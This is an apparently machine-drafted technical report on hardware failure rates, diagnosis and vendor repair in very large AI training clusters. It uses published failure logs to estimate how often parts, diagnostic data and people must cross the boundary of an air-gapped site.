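# Hardware failures and vendor repair in 100,000-accelerator AI clusters, and how an isolated site can control them

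## What breaks in a training cluster and why repair matters at an isolated site

A training cluster is a large group of computers that train a single AI model together over a fast network. The biggest clusters contain 100,000 or more accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In a cluster of that size, hardware fails every day, and technicians replace the faulty parts. The manufacturer often helps by reading the error logs, shipping spares, taking back the broken part or sending an engineer.

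For most operators, hardware failures and repairs are a matter of cost and lost time. They become a security matter when the operator has cut the cluster off from outside networks to protect the model, because repairs repeatedly move things across the boundary the operator wants to close.

### One server and its surroundings

A server of the NVIDIA H100 generation usually holds eight accelerators. NVIDIA's own version, the DGX H100, weighs 130 kilograms. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would contain 12,500 of these servers, so the table multiplies NVIDIA's published part counts for one DGX H100 by 12,500.

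| Part | In one server | What it does in training | In 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 8, with 80 GB each | Does the arithmetic; the HBM beside the chip holds the data in use | 100,000 |
| Processor (CPU) | 2 | Runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators | 25,000 |
| Host memory module | 32, together 2 TB | Buffers training data and, in some systems, saved training state | 400,000 |
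| Drive | 10 | Two hold the operating system, eight cache training data | 125,000 |
| Network card | 10 | Eight exchange results with other servers, two reach storage and management | 125,000 |
| Power supply | 6 | Feeds the server; four suffice at full load | 75,000 |

The HBM holds the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, and its activations, which are the intermediate results of a calculation. Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that staff can use to monitor and restart the machine remotely.

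Cables run from the network cards to switches, which pass data between servers. On the longer links, an optical transceiver at each end converts electrical signals to light and back. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, describes one such network. One layer of switches sits in the racks, a second joins the racks of a zone, and a third joins the zones of a building, with further links between buildings. Fans cool a DGX H100 by pushing about 31 cubic metres of air through it each minute. The newer DGX GB200, described in NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide, has 72 accelerators in a rack that draws about 120 kilowatts. Liquid carries heat away from the chips through shared pipes called manifolds.

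Technicians rarely repair any of this on the spot. Instead, they swap field-replaceable units, the smallest parts that staff exchange on site. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 such units in each machine at Google. At that rate, 12,500 servers would contain over 1.25 million units.

### Why one fault stops the whole run

In synchronous training, every accelerator processes its own share of the data and then exchanges gradients, the corrections to the weights, with the others. They all update their weights and begin the next step only after the exchange is complete. A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's system. If one accelerator drops out, the exchange cannot finish and the rest must wait. The communication software typically needs a fixed list of members at the start, so losing one means setting up all the connections again, which took Meta about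 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs.

The job then resumes from its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer state (the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight) and the position in the training data. The cluster has to repeat any work it did after that checkpoint.

A part can also slow training without stopping. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) describes "gray failures", in which an overheating component or a decaying optical link keeps working at reduced speed, sometimes for hours. Because all the chips wait for the slowest data exchange, one bad link can hold back thousands of healthy ones.

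An interruption is any event that stops the training job, while a replacement is the physical swap of one part for another. The difference matters at an isolated site because only a replacement needs a new part. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. For instance, an uncorrectable memory error may kill one process but leave the GPU usable. The paper cites two figures for the share of failures fixed by a restart: 22.7% across 19 large production jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. These figures differ too much to support a general rule. The remaining failures can't all be counted as replacements, because they include those fixed by a hardware reset.

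A part can also need replacing without having caused an interruption. If one of a DGX H100's six power supplies fails, the server keeps running on the others, but NVIDIA tells operators to replace the failed unit at once, with the server idle or shut down. A single bad server can also cause many interruptions before anyone finds it. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

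Software can reduce the training time lost to a failure. Meta's newer method divides the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so a fault stops only one group. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. A conventional restart takes 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. Their method cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises productive time to 80%, but a technician still has to repair or replace the broken part.

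### How failures add up

The average running time before a failure is the mean time to failure (MTTF). Suppose that each accelerator has an MTTF of M hours, fails at a constant rate, and fails independently of the others. The chance that one accelerator survives t hours is then e^(−t/M). The chance that all N of them survive is the product of N such terms, e^(−Nt/M). This is exactly the survival curve of a single device whose MTTF is M/N, so:

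MTTF of the job = MTTF of one accelerator ÷ number of accelerators

If a single accelerator runs for an average of 50,000 hours (M), or almost six years, between failures, a job on 100,000 accelerators (N) fails on average every half hour, or 48 times a day.

The 50,000 hours come from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, which starts from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, where 16,384 GPUs ran for 54 days with 419 failures. Dividing the GPU-hours by the failures gives roughly 50,000. The 419 failures include those with causes other than the GPUs, so not all of the 48 stops a day would be dead chips.

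*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compared the rule with 11 months of records from two Meta clusters and found that it matched the observed times to failure well for jobs of more than 32 GPUs. The largest jobs used about 4,000 GPUs, so applying the rule to 100,000 is a long extrapolation. Ferrero and colleagues cite the same arithmetic for network links, by which a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure in under half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average.

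The assumption that parts fail independently is weak. Parts from the same production run, or with the same firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), can share a defect. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of drive failures to one fatal firmware bug that left drives unable to accept new data. Parts also share power and cooling. The AI developer Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that several power events disabled its entire fleet, and that one large fault took down several 72-accelerator racks at once. Liquid cooling creates a similar dependence because the trays in a rack share the same manifolds. NVIDIA builds leak detection into the DGX GB200 for this reason.

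The failure rate also changes with a cluster's age. New clusters fail more often, partly because of manufacturing flaws and partly because of installation mistakes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open model, mentions badly seated cables among the problems of the first weeks. In *SIGMA* (2025), Microsoft's researchers recorded an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 accelerators of a new type, or one per 7,000 accelerator-hours. This is about seven times the Llama rate. At that rate, a new site with 100,000 accelerators would have a disruption roughly every four minutes. Some servers remain unreliable. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), servers that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and the developers kept them out of large training runs.

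These exceptions matter more for repair planning than the average does. A power fault that destroys parts in 50 servers counts as one interruption but leaves 50 servers to repair. An isolated site with only enough spares and escorts for an average day would run short after such a fault.

### From a fault to a swapped part

Repair starts with detecting the fault. On Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues ran health checks on every server every five minutes. A server with a serious problem, such as an inaccessible GPU or an uncorrectable memory error, is removed immediately, while one with a milder problem can finish its current job first. These checks miss some faults. The hardest to catch is silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes Meta's method for catching it, which is to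 compare the results of all GPUs in a server and identify the one that disagrees with the rest.

The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, then takes the server out of service. Training resumes on a spare, and the repair no longer delays the run, provided spares remain.

Diagnosis usually starts with the least invasive remedy. *Guard* (2026) describes a workflow of increasingly invasive steps with a health check after each, and Reflection's repairs range from a software reboot through a power cycle to handing the machine to the vendor. Google runs a suite of stress tests for many hours to check whether a machine is healthy. If it is not, software has to identify which of the hundred-odd units is at fault. Wen and colleagues tested a machine-learning system for this job against Google's hand-written rules on H100 servers. The system diagnosed 93.9% of cases automatically,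 compared with 83.1% for the rules, and cut average repair time by 18.3%, though the second figure is rough because the comparison included only 225 repairs. If repeated attempts fail, the case goes to expert technicians. An isolated site would have to employ such experts or let them in from outside.

For a suspected processor fault, Google's plan is to reseat the processor first (take it out and plug it back in), then replace it if the fault remains, and replace the motherboard only if that fails too. The server is tested again after each attempt. When the diagnosis is wrong, the technician removes a healthy part, so more parts leave the servers than break. Failure statistics do not show these extra removals. At Reflection, a repaired machine must pass an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours before it rejoins the fleet.

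Repair time depends heavily on the vendor. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing vendor repair. Microsoft's training team used to file support tickets by hand, and a repair took days. Its platform now opens the ticket automatically, fills in the diagnostic data and sends it to the company's cloud division, whose software removes the host and starts the repair. This is efficient because diagnostic data flows freely between the two teams, but an isolated site aims to prevent that flow when the repair team is outside.

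The operator can then return the removed part to the vendor or keep it and eventually destroy it. Returns are usually made under a return merchandise authorization (RMA), the vendor's permission and procedure for sending parts back.

### What crosses the boundary of an isolated site

An isolated site is a facility whose training network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Only the network is isolated, so vehicles and tools still pass through the gate, and repair moves parts, diagnostic data and people across it.

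Spare parts come into the site and failed units go out. Diagnostic data mostly goes out, as logs and test results that a vendor wants to see before it accepts a claim, but the vendor may also send back test software or new firmware. People bring in knowledge that the site lacks and leave with whatever they have seen or picked up.

One danger is theft of the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The weights fit on drives small enough to carry. A model with two trillion weights, the size that Salpekar and colleagues mention for one training run, takes up 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and the eight cache drives of one DGX H100 can store more than 30 terabytes. The operator decides whether those drives ever hold weights, since some training systems write checkpoints to local drives and others write them to remote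 storage or to the memory of other servers. An accelerator is a less obvious target, because in a large run each one works on a small slice of the model. Logs are harder to judge than drives or accelerators. Most contain temperatures and error codes, but a memory dump taken during a crash may contain whatever the machine was working on.

The other danger is tampering, mainly with parts coming into the site. An attacker who can reach a spare part before delivery could alter its firmware or add a component, and a visiting engineer could do the same inside the hall. The altered part might sabotage training, for example by introducing errors that look like ordinary silent data corruption. It might also be used to steal data. A network card with hidden storage could collect data until it appears to fail and goes back to the vendor under warranty. RAND, an American research institute, has defined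 Security Level 5 (SL5) for systems meant to withstand the most capable states, which have the means for such an operation.

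## Failure logs from single training runs

How often parts, diagnostic data and people cross an isolated site's boundary depends first on how often the hardware fails. The most detailed public evidence comes from the few AI developers that have published a log of a training run with a cause for each interruption. The two fullest logs come from Meta.

### The Llama 3 log of 2024

The older log covers 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, lists 466 interruptions. Meta planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades or dataset changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Even so, useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Only three interruptions required significant intervention by staff, and software handled the rest.

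Faulty GPUs caused the most interruptions, at 148. The GPUs' HBM caused 72, software bugs 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance of single servers 32. Most other server parts caused very few interruptions, with three each from drives and power supplies and two each from processors and host memory.

Meta printed 30.1% as the share for 148 interruptions, but the counts add up to 419, which makes the correct share 35.3%. The percentages in the table therefore add up to only about 95%. The same error affects the text, which attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems. The GPU rows total 268 interruptions, or 64%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on unstable network links, repeats the 30.1% figure.

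Meta also attributes about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The counts in the GPU, server and maintenance rows add up to 77% of the total, or 85% with network switches and cables included.

### Meta's 32,000-GPU job

Clusters of different sizes are easier to compare by daily interruptions per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 run, at eight GPUs per server, had 3.8. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3, about 40% lower, for a more recent job that Meta runs repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs. That job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training.

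Their table of causes covers 678 unexpected interruptions, and here the percentages match the counts. At 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day, that many interruptions would take about ten weeks. The table below compares the main causes with those of the Llama 3 run. The rate for each cause is calculated from its count, assuming that the average of 2.3 applies to the whole table.

| Cause | Llama 3 run: interruptions | Per 1,000 servers a day | 32,000-GPU job: interruptions (share) | Per 1,000 servers a day |
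|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 72 | 0.65 | 155 (22.9%) | 0.53 |
| PCIe devices | no such row | – | 122 (18.0%) | 0.41 |
| Communication timeouts | 7 | 0.06 | 61 (9.0%) | 0.21 |
| GPU compute | 148 | 1.34 | 50 (7.4%) | 0.17 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 0.49 | 48 (7.1%) | 0.16 |
| Server maintenance | 32 | 0.29 | 42 (6.2%) | 0.14 |
| Numerical errors, silent data corruption | 6 | 0.05 | 37 (5.5%) | 0.13 |
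| Network switches and cables | 35 | 0.32 | 36 (5.3%) | 0.12 |
| Drives | 3 | 0.03 | 30 (4.4%) | 0.10 |
| All others | 62 | 0.56 | 97 (14.3%) | 0.33 |
| Total | 419 | 3.79 | 678 | 2.30 |

HBM is now the largest cause, mainly because GPU compute faults have become rare. The rate of compute faults per server fell by almost 90%, while the rate of HBM faults fell by about a fifth. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in compute faults to earlier work on specific kinds of GPU failure and a policy of quickly isolating GPUs that misbehave. Some of the drop may come from relabelling, since the new PCIe category includes GPU errors that Meta might once have counted as faulty GPUs. But even if all 122 PCIe interruptions were counted as compute faults, the combined rate would be less than half the compute fault rate in the Llama 3 run.

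Memory faults may be harder to reduce because newer accelerators carry more memory. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which H100s with 96 GB had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 GB. The memory stacks share a package with the chip, so a technician can't swap them separately. If the damage is permanent and serious enough, the whole accelerator has to be replaced.

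PCIe connects a server's processors to devices such as GPUs, network cards and drives. Interruptions from such devices were negligible in the previous version of the job. Salpekar and colleagues describe two groups of faults. GPUs reported memory or parity errors, and a fatal firmware bug switched drives into read-only mode. Drives also have their own row, with 30 interruptions, and the paper does not specify how many of the 122 PCIe interruptions came from the firmware bug.

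That bug would be especially troublesome at an isolated site. A drive in read-only mode may still hold all its data, but staff cannot erase it by overwriting. The fix would normally be new firmware from the manufacturer, which the site would have to inspect and bring in.

Salpekar and colleagues put the hardware-related share at 78%, the same as for Llama 3. The rows that name a physical component or a numerical fault add up to only 65%, or 72% with server maintenance. To reach 78%, Meta must have also counted some interruptions from rows such as system reboots, kernel faults (failures in the core of the operating system) or communication timeouts. Those rows do not identify a part. A timeout means only that a data exchange stalled, and a reboot usually fixed the kernel faults.

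Meta has a good tool for finding the server responsible for a failure. It collects traces from every GPU and identifies the one the others are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Someone still has to find the faulty part in that server.

### One failure every 50 minutes or every 18

At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would stop about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. Yet Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of this size, which is 80 a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers. They don't explain why this is nearly three times the rate of their own 32,000-GPU job.

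They also describe the 18 minutes in three ways: as an estimate from the company's studies in the introduction, as a figure from production data in a later section, and as an assumption in the evaluation. It is unlikely to come from their run on 98,000 GPUs, a single short experiment in which they deliberately shut down a group of GPUs.

The number of GPUs per server cannot explain the gap, because each server would have to hold only about three. The network might explain part of it, since a job on 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings and depends on more switches and longer links than a job on 32,000. But network switches and cables caused only about 5% of the interruptions at the smaller scale, so they would have to fail about 35 times as often per server to explain the whole gap.

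New equipment is a more plausible cause. Microsoft's *SIGMA* paper reports that failures of newly deployed accelerators kept part of the cluster out of use. It adds that alerts designed for mature hardware often miss the new kinds of failure, which makes faulty machines harder to find and remove. Salpekar and colleagues do not say that Meta's 18-minute figure came from recently installed servers, but if it did, a higher failure rate than in the 32,000-GPU job would be unsurprising.

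The figure may also be a projection from older hardware. Kim and colleagues quote an estimate by Kokolis and colleagues at Meta of 0.23 hours between failures for a job on 131,072 GPUs, which is 18 minutes when rescaled to 100,000 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues studied research clusters of A100s, the generation before the H100. Salpekar and colleagues do not name this estimate as their source, so the match may be a coincidence. The two figures may also count different events, as one refers to interruptions of a job and the other to failures.

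The lower rate is at least consistent with the recovery time of the job it describes. The 32,000-GPU job lost 3–5% of its GPU time to recovery, or 43 to 72 minutes a day. With nine interruptions a day, each recovery took five to eight minutes on average, which is reasonable for a restart at this scale. At the higher rate, the job would have had about 26 interruptions a day and less than three minutes to recover from each, and the first training step after a restart can alone take longer than that.

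With a failure every 50 minutes, a conventional ten-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training, compared with 44% in Meta's calculation. The Llama 3 rate of 47 interruptions a day falls between the failure rates behind those two figures. On present evidence, the operator of a 100,000-accelerator site should plan for 30 to 80 interruptions a day, and for more in the first months.

### Seven servers behind 37 interruptions

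The number of interruptions in a training run can overstate the number of repairs needed. In the 32,000-GPU job, Meta traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, each of which stopped the job about five times on average.

The servers stayed in use for so long because the faults were hard to find. Some faults produced a "not a number" value, which a computer returns for an undefined calculation. Others caused silent data corruption, which Meta noticed only when it evaluated the model. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The researchers worked out which server had held those weights, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

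In that case, the evidence was in the model's weights. An operator could not send such evidence to a vendor or show it to a visiting engineer without revealing part of the model. An isolated site would need its own staff for this kind of investigation.

Meta's researchers have since built a test that finds such servers by running the same training twice or more and comparing the results. Ordinary training is unsuitable for this, because even healthy machines can give slightly different numbers each time, for instance when they add the same values in a different order. Meta removed these variations as follows:

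- Every run uses the same data at each step.
- The software turns off an optimized method for calculating attention, a central operation in language models.
- NVIDIA's library of neural network routines may use only algorithms that always give the same output for the same input.
- The feature that picks the fastest algorithm during a run is off.

Each server then trains on its own for a fixed number of steps and saves a checkpoint. Healthy servers produce equivalent checkpoints, so a server whose checkpoint differs from the rest is suspect. The test needs no outside help, which suits an isolated site. However, it may miss a fault that appears once a week, or one that only the optimized attention method triggers, because the test runs with that method off.

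ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had similar trouble. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU fault that depended on the type of number in the calculation. The team needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of the faulty hardware in ByteDance's clusters. On one occasion, running it cancelled a GPU clock frequency setting and slowed training.

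For the hardest cases, ByteDance replays the real training job on small groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The engineers first divide them into six groups of four consecutive machines and find that the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by the remainder after dividing each number by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. Two rounds are enough if only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues found was usually true. Unlike a single-server test, the method keeps the normal pattern of communication between machines.

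### Failures that a restart cures

ByteDance's main log is much larger than Meta's, but it is less useful for estimating repairs because it sorts incidents by symptom. It covers 778,135 training jobs over three months. The most common symptom was an error in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs (19,968 incidents, or 36%). Such an error can come from a broken GPU or a programming mistake. Wan and colleagues examined 62 cases of illegal memory access in large jobs and traced 41 to users' code and 21 to the infrastructure. In the full log, only 76 incidents are labeled "GPU unavailable" and 47 "disk fault".

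Two long ByteDance jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs, are closer to the Meta runs. The first trained a model for three months and had 143 incidents that led to the removal of one or more machines. The second lasted one month and had 80. Each job used 1,200 machines, so the rates were roughly 1.3 and 2.2 such incidents per 1,000 machines a day, which appears similar to Meta's experience.

Many of the machines ByteDance removed were healthy. When a job hangs without an error message, the software compares activity across all the machines and removes the whole group containing those that behave differently. In a 9,600-GPU job, a group can have eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. In one case, the software removed six machines, and several days of tests found defects in two of them. The ByteDance researchers accept this waste because restarting quickly matters more to them than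 keeping a few machines in use. An isolated site could do the same if it had the staff and equipment to test the machines itself. If it sent every suspect machine to a vendor instead, most of the machines removed in these groups would leave the site even though they were healthy.

Many interruptions don't require removing any hardware. Kim and colleagues cite two figures for the share of failures that are restartable, 22.7% from ByteDance and 73% from a study of 256 GPUs, but these figures measure different things.

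ByteDance's software first removes machines with obvious faults, which resolved 32.5% of the failures in 19 large jobs. When the cause is unclear, it runs diagnostic tests and removes any machine that fails them. It restarts the job on the same machines only if all the tests pass, which resolved 22.7% of the failures. The 22.7% probably underestimates the share that a restart could cure, because a restart might also have cured some of the failures that ended in a removal.

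The 73% comes from *Unicron*, in which He, Li and colleagues (2024) studied training on Alibaba's cloud and classed that share of errors as transient, meaning that a restart typically fixes them. They did not report, for each error, whether a restart was tried and whether it worked. They refer in one place to restarting the training processes and in another to restarting the system, which might include the kind of reset that Kim and colleagues exclude. They also report that hardware faults required removing a server "in 37% of cases". This cannot be a share of all errors, because 73% and 37% add up to more than 100%. If it means 37% of the remaining 27%, about 10% of all errors led to a removal.

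The mix of errors probably also differed. He and colleagues report one to seven failures a week in a typical set of 128 GPUs, which equals 9 to 63 per 1,000 servers a day, or roughly 4 to 27 times the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Hardware alone is unlikely to account for so many failures, so the Alibaba sample may contain many software errors that a restart can clear. A company that trains on the same cluster for months has time to fix such errors, so hardware faults make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

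At a site with 30 to 80 interruptions a day, staff would have 8 to 22 failures left to deal with each day if restarts fixed 73% of them, and 23 to 62 if restarts fixed 22.7%. ByteDance's share comes from jobs closer in size to a 100,000-accelerator cluster, so it is the safer basis for planning.

### Logs from newer hardware

Public logs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, are still small. The most detailed is Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, monitored 504 B200 GPUs in 63 servers for 55 days while another company trained a language model on 60 of them. It recorded 17 failure events, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. With so few events, the true rate could easily be from about 3 to 8, so the log is too small to show whether Blackwell servers fail more often than H100 servers.

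The most common identified fault, with five events, was in NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs in a server. Two events were memory errors, and in two others a GPU lost its connection to the server. The method is more likely to identify GPU faults than other faults, because Lablup relied mainly on error codes from the GPU driver, which do not cover network cards or optical cables.

The total also depends on the source of the count. In a closer analysis, Lablup counted every server that failed at each stop and found 21 failures, only 10 of which had an error code that identified the server and the time. The training software's records listed 23 runs that ended abnormally. As at Meta, some servers failed repeatedly, and one accounted for three of the ten failures with an error code.

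Lablup also tested automatic restarts. In 12 cases, the software kept restarting the job after a failure, and training resumed in four of them. In another case, it tried 30 times in a row without success. Most of the unsuccessful cases involved software or network problems that a restart could not fix.

In another incident, technicians replaced some hardware but nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the servers could not rejoin the cluster and the automatic restarts failed for hours. The operators later switched to floating licences, which any machine can use. A site without an outside connection would have to arrange its licences before the first repair.

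The other incident concerned storage. Loading the training data onto 60 servers took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no major problem. Five organizations, including NVIDIA and the storage vendor VAST Data, shared one monitoring system for the cluster. They compared its data, found the cause and cut the loading time to less than eight minutes. Lablup concludes that no team could have found the cause alone. An isolated operator would have to employ people with all these teams' skills or give vendors access to its monitoring data.

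There appears to be no public log of failures in Google's TPUs with a full list of causes. The only available figure is for silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how permanent GPU faults affect training, cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. The Llama 3 log includes six in 54 days, or about one every nine days. The rates are similar, but the comparison is loose without the number of TPUs.

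### What a job log leaves out

A job log reliably records what stops training, so it is the right basis for deciding how often to save checkpoints and how many servers to keep on standby. The need for spare parts and vendor visits depends on what technicians replace, which a job log records only incidentally.

A failure log can omit a GPU replacement, as happened with one of Lablup's GPUs. When a row of GPU memory becomes defective, the GPU can substitute a spare row. This GPU did so 254 times in 55 days, at an increasing pace, but it corrected the error each time and raised no error code. NVIDIA advises that operators can ignore such corrections. Eventually the server could no longer detect the GPU, and technicians replaced it. By contrast, several GPUs that did stop the job needed only a reset, according to NVIDIA's guidance for their error codes.

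Slow hardware can also be missing from the log. Lablup's operators noticed slow servers only when they compared the speed of different training sessions. Ferrero and colleagues cite measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and those from hardware faults can last much longer. The job keeps running during a slowdown, so a decaying optical transceiver may need replacing even though it never interrupted the job.

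A training run's failure log does not cover equipment outside the job. A storage server can lose a drive and carry on with its remaining copies of the data, and a standby server can develop a fault that nobody notices until the job needs it. Lablup's cluster had only three spare servers, and its operators often kept suspect machines out of the main job by giving them small tasks. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Some of the cluster's reserve therefore consisted of machines that the operators already distrusted, which the count of 17 failure events does not reflect. Counting the parts that such machines eventually need requires repair records for the whole cluster.

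## Long-term records of clusters: which faults end in a replaced part

Long-term records of whole clusters are rare, and most count errors rather than replaced parts. The few that count replaced parts suggest that very few GPU errors lead to a GPU replacement.

### Two Meta clusters with the same design

Kokolis and colleagues followed two of Meta's research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, for 11 months. The clusters ran 4 million jobs, which used more than 150 million GPU-hours. Both clusters consist of NVIDIA servers with eight A100 GPUs each. RSC-1 has about 16,000 GPUs and trains language models, among other things, while RSC-2 has about 8,000 and mainly serves vision research.

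A symptom often doesn't show which part is broken, so Meta's taxonomy sorts failures by whether the cause could lie in the user's program, the system software or the hardware. Some symptoms have only one possible origin. An uncorrectable memory error comes from hardware, and a program that runs out of memory usually has a bug. A communication timeout could have any of the three origins, so staff rule out unlikely causes until few remain. They also separate transient hardware errors from permanent ones that require a vendor to repair or replace the part, but the published counts do not make that distinction.

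Meta attributed a failed job to a fault if a health check had detected the fault in the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it ended. The table converts the published rates from failures per GPU-hour to failures per 1,000 servers per day.

| Cause of the failed job | Possible origin | RSC-1 | RSC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server stopped responding, no cause found | Unknown | 3.07 | 8.06 |
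| File system connection | System software | 1.65 | 0.58 |
| Network link between servers | Hardware | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Timeout of the GPU's system processor | System software | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| GPU memory | Hardware | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| PCIe | Hardware | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| GPU missing | Software or hardware | 0.15 | no such row |
| Host memory | Hardware | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| NVLink | Hardware | 0.05 | 0.09 |
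| Power supply | Not classified | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All others, including simultaneous faults | Mixed | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 8.9 | 12.0 |

Failures with no assigned cause are the largest category in both clusters, making up about a third of failures on RSC-1 and two thirds on RSC-2. File system problems and system processor timeouts stopped many jobs but probably required few replacement parts, and a driver update ended the timeouts. Network links were the largest physical cause, but most of the link failures on RSC-1 came from a handful of servers in the summer of 2024.

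### How Meta projects failures to larger jobs

The projection uses only jobs with more than 128 GPUs, because small experimental jobs fail less predictably. Kokolis and colleagues counted the large jobs that ended when a server stopped responding or that failed alongside a serious health-check alarm. They divided this count by the node-days the jobs had used, where a node-day is one server running for one day. The result, r, was 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2. For a job on N servers:

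MTTF in days = 1 ÷ (N × r)

A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 servers, so at the RSC-1 rate its MTTF is 1 ÷ (2,048 × 0.0065) = 0.075 days, or 1.8 hours. At 131,072 GPUs it is 14 minutes. At the RSC-2 rate, the MTTF is 5 hours for the smaller job and 38 minutes for the larger one. Only the failure rate per server, r, comes from the data. The MTTFs are calculated from r using the rule that failures rise in proportion to the number of servers.

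The paper's text gives an MTTF of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, but the formula gives 29 hours at that size and 7.2 hours at 4,096 GPUs. Elsewhere the paper gives an MTTF of around 10 hours for jobs of about 4,000 GPUs, so the 7.9 hours may belong to the larger size. *ReviveMoE* repeats the 7.9-hour figure for 1,024 GPUs.

For 100,000 GPUs, the RSC-1 rate implies a failure every 18 minutes and the RSC-2 rate one every 49 minutes. These almost match the two possible rates in Meta's later work on 100,000-GPU training. RSC-1 and RSC-2 have the same operator, servers and network design, so new hardware is not the only possible reason for a gap this large. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the jobs on RSC-1 put more strain on its GPUs.

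Staff also swapped GPUs on RSC-1 at about three times the rate on RSC-2. The failure rate on RSC-1 was 2.8 times that on RSC-2, so replacements may rise roughly in proportion to interruptions, though two clusters are weak evidence. Meta did not publish the number of swaps, which would have been the study's most useful figure for planning spares.

The 30-day average rate on RSC-1 also varied widely, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023. In the spring of 2024, Meta added a health check for file system connections, and problems with those connections became a leading cause. Failures from the faulty network links followed. A new check tends to raise the measured rate because it reveals faults that were probably there before.

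At the peak rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every seven minutes. But the driver bug needed a software fix, and the link failures came from very few servers. An isolated site that ordered spare GPUs in proportion to its interruptions would have ordered far too many in those months.

### GPU errors and what each requires

The most detailed public record of GPU errors comes from Delta, a University of Illinois system used by researchers across the United States. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) compares Delta's 448 A100s, which have 40 GB of memory each, with its 608 H100s, which have 96 GB each. The data cover 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s, or 11.7 million GPU-hours in total. The H100s are part of NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a GPU and a CPU, so some results may not carry over to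 a DGX H100.

The researchers searched the system logs for selected XID codes, the numbered error messages of NVIDIA's GPU driver. A faulty GPU can log the same message many times, so they counted identical messages from one GPU as a single error if each came within five seconds of the last. The table lists the counts. The remedies come from the study and, for codes 31, 79 and 94, also from NVIDIA's guidance as Lablup summarizes it.

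| Error (XID code) | A100s | H100s | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management error (31) | 8,863 | 1,737 | Restart of the program; often an invalid memory access or driver bug |
| System processor error (119, 120) | 3,857 | 3 | GPU reset or server reboot |
| NVLink error (74) | 1,922 | 0 | GPU reset or attention from staff |
| Power management communication error (122, 123) | 77 | 0 | No remedy specified |
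| Uncorrectable memory error (several codes) | 34 | 24 | Row remapping, which takes effect at the next GPU reset |
| Failed row remapping (64) | 0 | 8 | GPU reset; replacement if it keeps happening |
| Contained memory error (94) | 13 | 14 | Restart of the program |
| Uncontained memory error (95) | 11 | 19 | GPU reset or attention from staff |
| GPU lost from the bus (79) | 10 | 0 | Server reboot or attention from staff; often a loose connection |

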